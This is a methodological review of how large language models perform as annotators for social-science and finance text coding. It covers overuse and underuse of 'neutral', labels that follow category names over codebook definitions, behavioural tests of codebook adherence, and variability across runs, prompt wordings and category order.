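Kappa was higher for sentiment, at 0.56, but the models may still have judged sentiment poorly, because mistakes that several models share also count as agreement. Only a comparison with gold labels can reveal such mistakes. Any kappa for a rare category should be reported with a table like the one above.

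### English texts

Models sometimes overuse fallback labels even without an instruction to default to them. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) gave three small open models 280 English tweets about abortion and asked them to label each tweeter's stance as against, favor or none. The prompt had no default rule. Kotte also had the models label 500 other tweets as hate speech or not.

| | Share "against" abortion | Share "hate speech" |
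|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 27.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.9% | 70.6% |

All three models used "against" too rarely and "none" too often. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen instead overused the harsh label. Kotte suggests that training teaches models to give socially acceptable answers, which may mean softening a political stance in one task and condemning a tweet in another. This explanation is hard to refute because it fits errors in both directions, and Kotte acknowledges that the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training.

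Rewording the prompt changed Mistral's share of "against" labels but left it well below the gold figure. The share fell to 37.1% when Kotte added a statement about safety and fairness, and rose to 53.9% when the model reasoned briefly before answering.

Models sometimes fail to pick a side even when "neutral" is not an option. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) allowed only "favor" or "against" as labels for 20,914 texts about three American politicians. Llama gave neither answer for 61% of the texts, Mistral for 22% and GPT for 0.04%. The study counts all of these responses as neutral, though some may have been refusals or formatting errors. Constrained decoding would have forced the models to choose one of the two labels for every text.

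A larger comparison shows why one error rate can mislead. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues had GPT-4o label 150,030 phrases from film reviews. Of the phrases that people had rated positive, it labelled 31% neutral, but it also labelled 25% of the neutral phrases negative. The first figure alone would suggest that GPT-4o overuses "neutral" as a fallback label.

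| Label | Human coders | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 49,767 | 35,881 |
| Neutral | 57,480 | 61,886 |
| Negative | 42,782 | 52,262 |

The number of "neutral" labels rose by only 8%, while "positive" labels fell by 28% and "negative" labels rose by 22%. GPT-4o's labels had mostly moved one step toward the negative end. The researchers had converted average human scores into three categories using cut-offs they chose themselves, so other cut-offs would have given somewhat different results.

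### Too little "neutral" in finance

In financial texts, models' underuse of "neutral" is better documented than their overuse of it. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) tested OpenAI models on the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of 4,845 sentences from financial news, each labeled by five to eight people. The table gives the share of sentences with each label.

| Label | Human coders | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, short reasoning first | o3-mini |
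|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 28.2% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| Neutral | 59.3% | 48.8% | 45.7% | 33.0% | 30.6% |
| Negative | 12.5% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 19.7% | 17.0% |

"Neutral" became rarer when GPT-4.1 reasoned before answering, and it was rarest with o3-mini, which always does so. For example, o3-mini labelled a sentence about a company's presence in a few American towns "positive" because it suggested growth. The extra steps gave the model more chances to infer something the sentence did not state. None of these models is current.

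People find this boundary difficult too. The human coders agreed 98.7% of the time when the choice was between positive and negative, but only 75.2% when it was between positive and neutral. Another group of people might therefore have chosen the same label as the model in some of the cases counted as errors.

*FinNLI* (2025) gives a similar result for a different task. A model reads two statements about finance and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). On one test set, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 209 of 490 neutral pairs as ones where the second statement followed. It made the reverse mistake, labelling a pair neutral when the second statement did follow, for only 60 of 953 pairs.

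Finance models sometimes default to "neutral". In one sentence from the corpus by Gyawali and colleagues, a company's debt fell from 65.1% to 59.0% of its capital. Llama 3.3 70B answered "neutral" because the sentence only stated the two ratios, while the gold label was "positive" because the company had reduced its debt. Llama's answer would be defensible under the economist's codebook, since the company did not describe any effect on profits. A codebook should therefore specify whether coders may infer an effect that the text does not state.

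In that study, worked examples with reasoning raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average, which seems to contradict the PhraseBank result. But the gold labels came from o3-pro, which also reasons before it answers, so reasoning may just have moved the other models' answers closer to o3-pro's. If o3-pro underuses "neutral", the gold labels contain too few neutral labels. Human reviewers agreed with more than 97% of o3-pro's justifications for one company's earnings calls, but they could see its answers, and agreeing with an answer is easier than producing one independently.

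### How a slight preference becomes a large error

The direction of the error may vary so much because software usually records only the most likely label. Suppose a model gives each of 100 ambiguous passages a 55% probability of "neutral" and 45% of "negative". If those probabilities are accurate, about 45 of the passages are negative, but the software labels all 100 neutral. A different prompt or model that reverses the two probabilities would produce 100 negative labels.

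None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would account for large changes after small edits to a prompt. An economist who can save the probabilities could add them up instead of counting labels, which would give 45 negative passages in this example. That works only if the probabilities are accurate, so the economist would first have to check against gold labels that about 45% of such passages are negative.

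### Separate codes for separate meanings

If the label set includes "mixed" and the abstention options, "neutral" only has to cover passages that discuss a topic without evaluating it. These codes can be merged later, but splitting a merged code means labelling the texts again. The economist also has to decide in advance which codes count in the denominator of the index.

A rule such as "if in doubt, choose neutral" mixes doubtful cases with clearly neutral ones, so it should be dropped. An "unsure" code may become a new fallback label, but researchers can at least count those passages and read some of them. Labeling the gold sample with and without the rule would show how many neutral labels it causes.

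Examples in the prompt can also clarify the boundary. In *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025), models without examples usually mislabelled neutral texts. Adding a few labelled examples improved the results for "neutral" without making them worse for "positive" or "negative".

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human coders on the texts of 14 political-science papers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and both kinds of disagreement were concentrated in the same difficult texts. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among both people and the more capable models. If two trained coders often disagree about "neutral", the economist should revise the definition before changing the model. Models can still miss a rare category even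 when overall agreement is good.

### Recall for each category

Reporting recall for each category shows failures that overall accuracy can miss. If a model answered "no" on hatefulness for all 500 Bengali comments, its recall would be 100% for "no" and 0% for "yes".

A model's total can match the gold total even when many of its individual labels are wrong. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of Kotte's tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the gold labels, but it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. These errors cancelled out in the total, but they would bias a comparison between groups if the misses came mainly from one group and the false alarms from another.

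F1 scores for each category are more informative than a single average, but they don't show whether a model overuses or underuses a label. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.85 for "neutral" on the PhraseBank and only 0.67 for "positive". In Vamvourellis and Mehta's results, o3-mini had almost the same F1 for "positive", 0.66, with a recall of 95% and a precision of 51%. It overused the label, but a model with those two figures reversed would have the same F1 and underuse it. Researchers should therefore report precision and recall separately, preferably with the full table of gold labels against model labels.

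### Samples enriched with rare cases

A random sample contains few cases of a rare category, so the economist can add more of them to the gold sample by drawing separately from the passages the model labelled "negative" and from those it gave a fallback label.

Suppose the model labels 300 passages "negative" and gives the other 2,200 a fallback label. A coder reads 100 of the first group at random and finds that 80 are right, which suggests about 240 correct labels. The coder then reads 200 of the second group at random and finds six that are negative, which suggests about 66 missed cases. Estimated recall is 240/(240 + 66), or 78%. This estimate is rough because the coder found only six missed cases. The sample size needed depends on how rare the category is.

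The economist would have found none of the missed cases by reading only the passages labelled "negative". To find more, the economist can search the second group for words such as "covenant" or look for passages on which two models disagree. These passages can help revise the codebook, but the recall estimate should use only the random draws, since a keyword search misses indirect mentions.

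## Labels that follow the category's name instead of its definition

A model can find the right topic in a passage and still apply the wrong rule to it. For example, it may label a costly pay rise "positive", in the everyday sense of good news, although the economist's codebook defines "positive" by the effect on profits.

The model's training data contained the everyday sense of a word many thousands of times, while the researcher's definition appears only once, in the prompt. The definition therefore has to outweigh a strong association, which is hardest when a codebook departs from ordinary usage. For example, BFRS, a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, excludes clashes with state forces from its "riot" category, so a mob that beats police officers counts as a "violent political demonstration" even though everyday English would call it a riot. Similarly, a researcher might restrict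 "terrorism" to attacks on civilians, while many news reports also use the word for attacks on soldiers.

Codebook adherence means assigning labels by the written definitions and exclusions, whatever the names suggest.

### Why accuracy scores miss the error

For most texts the name and the definition lead to the same label, so a model can score well by using only the name. Suppose the economist's gold sample has 300 passages and four topics, or 1,200 labels, and 40 of those labels are for pay rises that hurt profits. A model that gets all 40 wrong and everything else right is 96.7% accurate, but its wage index would rise whenever managers complained about the cost of pay. If a labour shortage later made such complaints more common, accuracy would fall below 96.7%.

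Comparing a model's labels with human gold labels does not always reveal the problem, because people can take the same shortcut as the model. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-date transcripts for attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both seem to have treated negative wording as rejection. This was a single study of a prediction task, but it shows how two coders can agree without measuring the right thing.

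### Definitions that nobody writes down

Sometimes the model has no definition to follow. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) compares how four well-known event codebooks define a protest.

| Codebook | Violence by protesters | Minimum size | Gathering in favour of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Included | "A large number" | Not mentioned |
| ACLED | Excluded | Three people | Excluded |
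| CAMEO | Included, as a riot | None stated | Coded as diplomatic cooperation |
| Crowd Counting Consortium | Included | None | Coded as a rally |

A report of angry youths smashing shop windows could therefore be correctly labeled "protest" in one dataset and "not protest" in another. A researcher who only asks a model "Is this a protest?" has not told it which definition to use.

Human coders used to force that choice by asking whether strikes count or how many people must attend. A model returns plausible labels even when the codebook leaves such questions open, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure. They separate errors caused by an incomplete codebook from errors in applying a complete one. A better model can reduce only the second kind. Statistical corrections that use gold labels can't reduce the first kind either, because the human coders who produced those labels worked from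 the same incomplete codebook.

Readers of published research often cannot check a category's definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that most of the studies it replicated had not published their codebooks, so it reconstructed the codebooks from the articles, with GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid, and checked each part against the text.

Asking the model to supply the missing definition from its general knowledge doesn't help much. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group that mixed common words with new meanings, invented words, and terms that kept their usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about how the terms were used.

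| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Written by the model from general knowledge | 71% |
| The vocabulary's own definition | 97% |

The model's own definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Stronger models also struggle when the definition is missing. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words with their usual meaning.

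### Seven tests of codebook adherence

In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), later published in *Political Analysis*, Halterman and Keith proposed seven behavioural tests of whether a model uses the definitions it receives. In each test, the codebook allows only one correct result.

| Test | Change to the prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | None | Only labels from the codebook |
| Definition recovery | A definition from the codebook replaces the document | The label for that definition |
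| Codebook examples | An example from the codebook replaces the document | The label that the codebook gives it |
| Category order | The categories appear in a different order | The same labels as before |
| Exclusion rule | The codebook gains an exclusion, the document gains a trigger word, or both | A changed label only when both are present |
| Generic labels | Names such as "LABEL_1" replace the real ones | The placeholder for the matching definition |
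| Swapped labels | Each name moves to a different definition | The name now attached to the matching definition |

The first four need no gold labels, so a researcher can run them before paying for any hand coding.

For the exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. They tested four versions of the prompt, with both additions, each one alone, and neither. A model passes only if it answers all four correctly, because a model that ignores the exclusion would still get three right.

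Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, did well on the first three tests. They did poorly on the exclusion test and labelled less accurately when the category names were generic or swapped. In a separate experiment on the BFRS codebook, the full codebook gave Mistral its best score. But once the researchers had removed the clarifications and examples, also removing the definitions raised the score.

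Individual errors also fit this pattern. Mistral labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as welfare, although the welfare category explicitly excludes education. It also labelled a demonstration a "rally" when the article's first sentence contained that word.

### Definitions under the wrong names

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a larger version of the swapped-label test on three political datasets: reports of American protests, the BFRS reports and sentences from party manifestos. In each codebook, they moved every definition, along with its clarifications and examples, to another category's name. If the definition of a rally appears under "march", the correct label for a report of a rally is "march".

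The table gives the results for Mistral 7B, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 documents per dataset.

| Label matches | Protests | Violence in Pakistan | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplied definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| The original name | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Neither, but a valid label | 32.4% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| No valid label | 1.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

The codebooks had 8, 12 and 49 categories, so random guessing would match the supplied definition about 12.5%, 8% and 2% of the time. Mistral did little better than that, but its labels clearly followed the original category names only in the protest dataset. In the other two datasets, most labels matched neither the name nor the definition, so the rearranged codebook seems mainly to have disrupted the model's labeling.

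A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave less confused answers but still followed the names more often than the definitions. On a smaller sample with one rearrangement, it followed the supplied definition for 24.5% of protest reports and kept the original name for 57%. For BFRS reports, the figures were 24.5% and 45%. It followed the definition for none of the manifesto sentences and kept the original name for 49.5%.

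*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can label more accurately without becoming more reliable in this sense. The task was political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. The rules can be subtle. An activist's announcement of a hunger strike counts as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as a concession.

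The researchers tested four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on increasingly detailed codebooks. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. But when the researchers swapped the category names, the score for following the definitions was only 0.105 with the short codebook and 0.081 with the detailed one. Reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

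### Whether swapping definitions is a fair test

A research assistant who found the definition of a march under the heading "rally" would probably ask whether it was a mistake. With nobody to ask, the assistant might quietly correct it. The swap test counts that correction as a failure, although it may be the most sensible response.

There is some evidence that a capable model can detect such a conflict. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave four models deliberately wrong definitions for a logic task, such as defining "contradiction" as a case in which the second statement must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted, but the three smaller models answered anyway.

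The prompts used by He and colleagues were more contradictory than intended, because the researchers swapped the names in the codebook but left some original names in the instructions, definitions and sample outputs. A low score could therefore be due to the conflicting instructions as much as to the familiar names. The researchers also did not give the swapped codebooks to human coders, so the scores have no human baseline.

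Generic labels such as "LABEL_1" are a fairer test because they have no usual meaning for a definition to contradict. With these labels and the short codebook, He and colleagues' models scored 0.566, not far below their accuracy of 0.612 with the real names, though the two measures differ slightly. Models that received labelled examples but no definitions scored only 0.152, so the models did use the definitions when the labels had no familiar meaning.

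A good category name can contain useful information, so a lower score with generic labels is not always a failure. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a higher F1 for the BFRS category "Other" with its real name than with an anonymous label. The word "other" correctly indicates that the category is for whatever fits nowhere else, and it may be clearer than the written entry.

Another fair test is to replace a definition with a realistic alternative. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested this with toxic comments. Some researchers count only attacks on a group, such as a religion or race, as toxic, while others count any disruptive behaviour in an online game. Nine models, none of them current, labelled comments from five datasets using the correct definition and definitions borrowed from related tasks.

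The models' labels changed with the definition they were given. With narrow definitions, the share of comments they labelled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and with broad ones it was 9 to 13 points too high. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so researchers could not have used it to detect that the definition was wrong for the data.

Models that respond to a definition can still misapply it to individual texts. When the models had only the category's name and labelled a comment wrongly, extra instructions or examples corrected the label just 34.8% of the time. Some of the uncorrected errors may be mistakes in the gold labels. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct one (82.6% compared with 82.0%), which suggests that the original coders did not always follow their codebook.

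### Current models

The audits by Mishra and colleagues and by He and colleagues tested only open models, most of them small, so their percentages are a poor guide to current commercial models. Wu and Xiao tested newer models on 1,244 short questions in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. The last two differ enough that a researcher who switches to a cheaper model should repeat the test.

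This is strong evidence that the best models can follow an unusual definition when the prompt states it, but weaker evidence that they can follow a codebook. Answering a short question with one redefined word is much easier than choosing among dozens of overlapping categories, each with its own exclusions.

Wu and Xiao also used questions about real contracts, which are closer to that difficulty. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, so the distributor does not have to report misuse of a similar name that is not listed. Adding the contract's definition to the prompt corrected only about half of the errors on such questions. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key, which a model drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13.

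### When detailed instructions make the difference

The best evidence that models do use long codebooks comes from experimental economics. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) varied how much of three codebooks, each written for human coders, they included in the prompt. One codebook covers whether a player's message contains a promise. The other two cover "level-k" reasoning, the number of steps a player thinks ahead about what others will do. A level-0 player does not reason about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

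The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on messages where two human coders had agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest ones.

| Task | One-line description | Full instructions | Full instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Level-k, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Level-k, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

Detailed instructions raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on both level-k tasks. Extra reasoning did not make up for a lack of detail, and it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when the model had only the one-line description of the voting game. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that researchers should focus on the content of the codebook instead of on prompt-writing tricks, and these results support that conclusion.

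But they do not show whether a definition can override a familiar name. "Level 2" has almost no everyday meaning, so it works much like a generic label, and the model has to rely mostly on the instructions. "Promise" is a familiar word, and the full instructions barely changed the model's accuracy on it. That could mean that the codebook's definition matches ordinary usage, or that the model followed ordinary usage despite the definition. The 14-point gain from examples shows that the model still had something to learn about what the coders counted as a promise, so the first explanation is incomplete.

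### Fine-tuning and labelled examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on texts that people have already labelled. It can raise accuracy a great deal. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith raised Mistral's score on the BFRS data from 0.53 to 0.82. (This is weighted F1, an average in which common categories count for more.)

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on each of their three datasets and repeated the audit to see how the models handled changed definitions. After fine-tuning, the models kept the original name more often in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the supplied definition rose reliably in only one case, by 2.0 points. This is unsurprising because every training example used the original names. Fine-tuning therefore suits a codebook that is final. If the economist later changes the definition of "positive",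 the model may keep applying the old one even though the prompt contains the new one.

A simpler remedy is to search a collection of labelled texts for those most similar to the new one and add them to the prompt as examples. With the BFRS codebook and 20 such examples, Mistral's weighted F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774. But giving each report the most common label among its 20 examples, without using a language model, scored 0.760. Most of the gain came from the labels on similar texts, so it is not evidence that the model applied the definitions better.

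The examples can override a correct codebook. Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the examples but left the definitions unchanged. Among reports that the models had previously given one of those two labels, Mistral switched to the other for 65%, and Llama 3.3 70B for 79%. When the swapped labels were "protest" and "rally", the figures were 44% for Mistral and 20% for Llama.

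This also makes examples useful when a codebook changes. When the researchers swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral scored 0.370 against the new definitions. Once they relabelled the examples to match, Mistral's score rose to 0.739, close to the 0.774 it had reached with the original codebook. Researchers who revise a definition should therefore relabel or delete every example the change affects.

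Similar examples can also make a model look more accurate than it is if they come from the same source as the text being labeled. When Mishra and colleagues excluded examples from the same party manifesto, Mistral's score on manifesto sentences fell from 0.551 to 0.483. The economist should likewise test the model without examples from the same company's calls.

### Better names and smaller questions

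The simplest remedy is to choose names that match the definitions. A model should be less likely to judge a pay rise by its everyday meaning if the categories are called "raises profits" and "lowers profits" instead of "positive" and "negative". The evidence is indirect, since these studies tested neutral names instead of more accurate ones. But a familiar name with an unfamiliar meaning seems to be the worst choice. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which PaLM 540B, an old Google model, had more trouble with familiar words that had new definitions than with invented words. The models Wu and Xiao tested also made more errors on redefined words than on invented ones when the prompt gave no definition.

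Pita proposes testing each part of a complicated definition separately. The model answers one question for each condition and quotes the supporting text, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a label. The economist could ask whether the managers discuss pay, whether they describe an effect on profits, and whether that effect is good or bad. A short program would then assign the label, so the word "positive" would never appear in the prompt.

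The event-coding results give this approach some support. An older system that checks hand-written statements based on the codebook, then works through a decision tree, scored 0.824 on He and colleagues' data. The best prompt for a general-purpose model averaged 0.633. But errors add up. If the model answers each of three questions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time, though the separate answers show which step went wrong.

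Before choosing a model, the economist can also ask each candidate to explain in its own words when talk about wages counts as positive. Casanova and colleagues found that models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. The correlation was moderate (0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets), so comparing explanations can help to shortlist models but cannot replace a test on real passages.

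### Testing the cases where name and definition disagree

The most informative passages are those where the category's name and its definition lead to different labels, such as passages about pay rises that hurt profits or pay cuts that help them. The economist should collect several dozen of these, have human coders label them using the written definition, and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

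The economist can also have the model label these passages under two sensible codebooks, one defining "positive" as good for the company's profits and the other as good for its employees. The label for a pay rise that reduces margins should change from "negative" to "positive", while the label for a bonus scheme that raises both pay and profits should stay the same. Researchers who study protests could do this with the ACLED and Crowd Counting Consortium definitions, which differ on violent protests. Neither codebook looks like a mistake, so if a model gives violent protests the same label under both, the error can't be explained as an attempt to correct the codebook.

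## Labels that change with the run, the prompt or the model version

Unlike a program that counts words, which gives the same result every time, a language model may label the same passage about wages "negative" in one run and "neutral" in the next. A slightly different prompt or a newer model may produce "positive".

Repeatability is how often a second measurement gives the same label, and correctness is how often the label is right. A model that labels every passage "neutral" is perfectly repeatable but often wrong. Poor repeatability still limits correctness, because when two runs label a passage differently, at least one of them is wrong. If two runs disagree on 10% of passages, their average error rate is therefore at least 5%.

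### The same prompt run twice

If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 and "neutral" 0.4, and the software draws the label at random using those probabilities, two runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. At zero, the software always takes the most likely label, so many researchers choose that setting and expect identical output.

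They may not get it, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer rounds every result to a whole number. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 1,000 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 0.8 to 1, and the total is 1,001.

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but a customer's request may land in a different batch each time. The resulting differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the output when the two highest scores are close together. If a one-word label changes between runs at temperature zero, the model's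 two highest scores were therefore probably close.

These differences are more likely to affect longer answers, since one changed word early in a chain of reasoning can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures the effect by running the same test under 12 combinations of hardware and settings and calculating how much accuracy varies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a case in which such technical differences changed results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

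Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, does not solve the problem, because the rounding differences don't come from those draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that output can vary even with a fixed seed, a temperature of zero and one request at a time.

Engineers can remove the dependence on batches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations and got identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first version of this fix took about 61.5% longer to produce the same amount of text. An economist can use the slower method on their own machine but can't make a commercial provider use it.

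A label also doesn't show how uncertain the model was. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models, A or B, was better and recorded the probability it gave to A. The probability ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that the range persisted at temperature zero. Taking the most likely answer would give A every time, even though random draws would give B between 8% and 32% of the time. All their experiments used the same pair of business models, so the results show that large swings can occur but not how common they are.

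### Repeated runs on financial texts

*Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) is the largest test of run-to-run changes in finance. Wang and Wang ran five kinds of task 50 times each over 50 days, with a different random seed each time, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The texts included annual-report sections, news articles, earnings calls and statements by the US Federal Reserve.

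| Task | Consistency over 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is about the future | Fleiss' kappa above 0.93 for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini |
| Sentiment | Fleiss' kappa above 0.94 |
| Sorting Federal Reserve statements into several categories | Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Summaries and written answers | Very similar meaning, but length varied by 8% to 15% on average |
| Forecasts of future earnings | Large differences between runs for the older models, smaller ones for GPT-4o |

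On the first task, both models gave more than 92% of sentences the same label in all 50 runs. This is a strict test, because a model that gives a sentence its usual label 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of doing so in all 50 runs.

Newer models were not always more consistent, as GPT-3.5-turbo varied less than GPT-4o-mini on the Federal Reserve statements. Each model was highly consistent with itself, but the two produced different mixes of positive, neutral and negative labels. An economist could therefore find almost no variation across 50 runs of either model and still get a different index by switching to the other model.

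Wang and Wang also compared the models with the experts who had labelled the Financial PhraseBank. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half the sentences and less consistent on fewer than 9%. Even where the experts disagreed significantly, the models' runs agreed 96.8% to 98.3% of the time. The comparison is partly unfair because it sets one model's agreement with itself against agreement between different people. It would be fairer to have each expert label the same sentences twice. The consistent labels on disputed sentences also call for caution, because they don't show that the text supports more than one reading.

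In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, five times each, and measured both repeatability and correctness. They calculated agreement twice, first leaving out invalid answers such as "neutral" and then counting them as disagreements. A model that often ignores the instructions can look reliable if a researcher reports only the first figure.

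The models gave the same label in all five runs for 90% to 98% of the articles. Their accuracy was 76% to 88%, measured against a commercial news service's sentiment labels. A model can therefore give the same label in every run and still be wrong. Some small models, including Gemma 3 1B, matched the service's labels more often than larger ones did.

All 14 models did no better than chance at predicting which way the share price moved. This is a poor test of whether they classified the articles correctly, since good news often fails to raise a price. But it shows that labels can be almost perfectly repeatable and still have no predictive value.

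### A reworded prompt

Two researchers with the same codebook will rarely write the same prompt. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) tested how much this matters by writing 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational. Liu ran them at temperature zero on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which is current, and measured the share of texts that got the same label from two prompts.

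agreement = texts with the same label under both prompts / all texts

Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, so Liu reports the average agreement and how much it varies across the pairs. A low average means that wording matters in general, and a wide spread means that some wordings produce labels that differ much more from the rest.

One task was to sort 500 questions by type of answer, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini's labels from any two prompts agreed about 71% of the time on average. Its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini was most accurate when told to identify the type of answer that the question expects, and least accurate when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect.

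Both of those prompts listed the six category names without defining them. The wording may matter less when a full codebook explains how to label difficult cases, so the 26-point range shows a risk of short prompts and may overstate the effect in more careful projects.

The other task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale. Liu found that rewording the prompt barely changed the models' average closeness to the correct rating, which ranged from 0.755 to 0.770 for GPT-4o mini. Liu concludes that the models relied on stored facts and were "stubborn", giving the same wrong answers whatever the wording. The exact ratings don't fully support this, because pairs of prompts produced the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the claims. Most of the changes were only a step or two along the scale, which the closeness score counts as a small error.

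In the business-model experiment by Camuffo and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms moved the result by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Rearranging the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder moved it by 85 points. But this changes the question, and a person asked to take an activist's viewpoint might also answer differently. The 85-point shift is therefore a reason to specify the viewpoint in the codebook rather than evidence of instability.

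Researchers often reword prompts to try to improve them. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested three popular additions on six open models and four tasks. The additions were telling the model that it is an expert political scientist, asking it to reason step by step, and giving it labelled examples. One task was to find sentences about environmental impacts in European Parliament speeches and judge how distant the speech made those impacts seem. Another was to judge whether news articles were positive about the American economy. The table gives some of the largest changes in macro-F1.

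| Model and task | Addition to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, environmental impacts | Expert role | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1, environmental impacts | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1, economic news | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek R1, environmental impacts | Labelled examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Across all models, the expert role and step-by-step reasoning had average effects close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Llama 3.1, for example, did worse with the expert role. Labelled examples helped some weaker models but slightly lowered the average scores of the two strongest, GPT OSS and Qwen 3. A prompting technique that worked in one paper may therefore make labels worse with a different model or task.

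### The order of the categories and the form of the answer

A model may favour an answer because it comes first or last in the list. To measure this, a researcher can run the same passages with the categories in a different order and count the labels that change. Reversing the codebook in a study by He and colleagues changed about a fifth of the labels but barely affected accuracy, so an accuracy score can miss the problem. Messing cites a similar finding from a multiple-choice test, where small changes in the order of the answers moved models up to eight places in a ranking.

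Randomising the order of the categories for each passage turns a consistent bias towards one category into random error, which is usually less harmful, but individual labels may still depend on the order. For a small dataset, a researcher can run every passage in both orders and have someone read those whose label changes.

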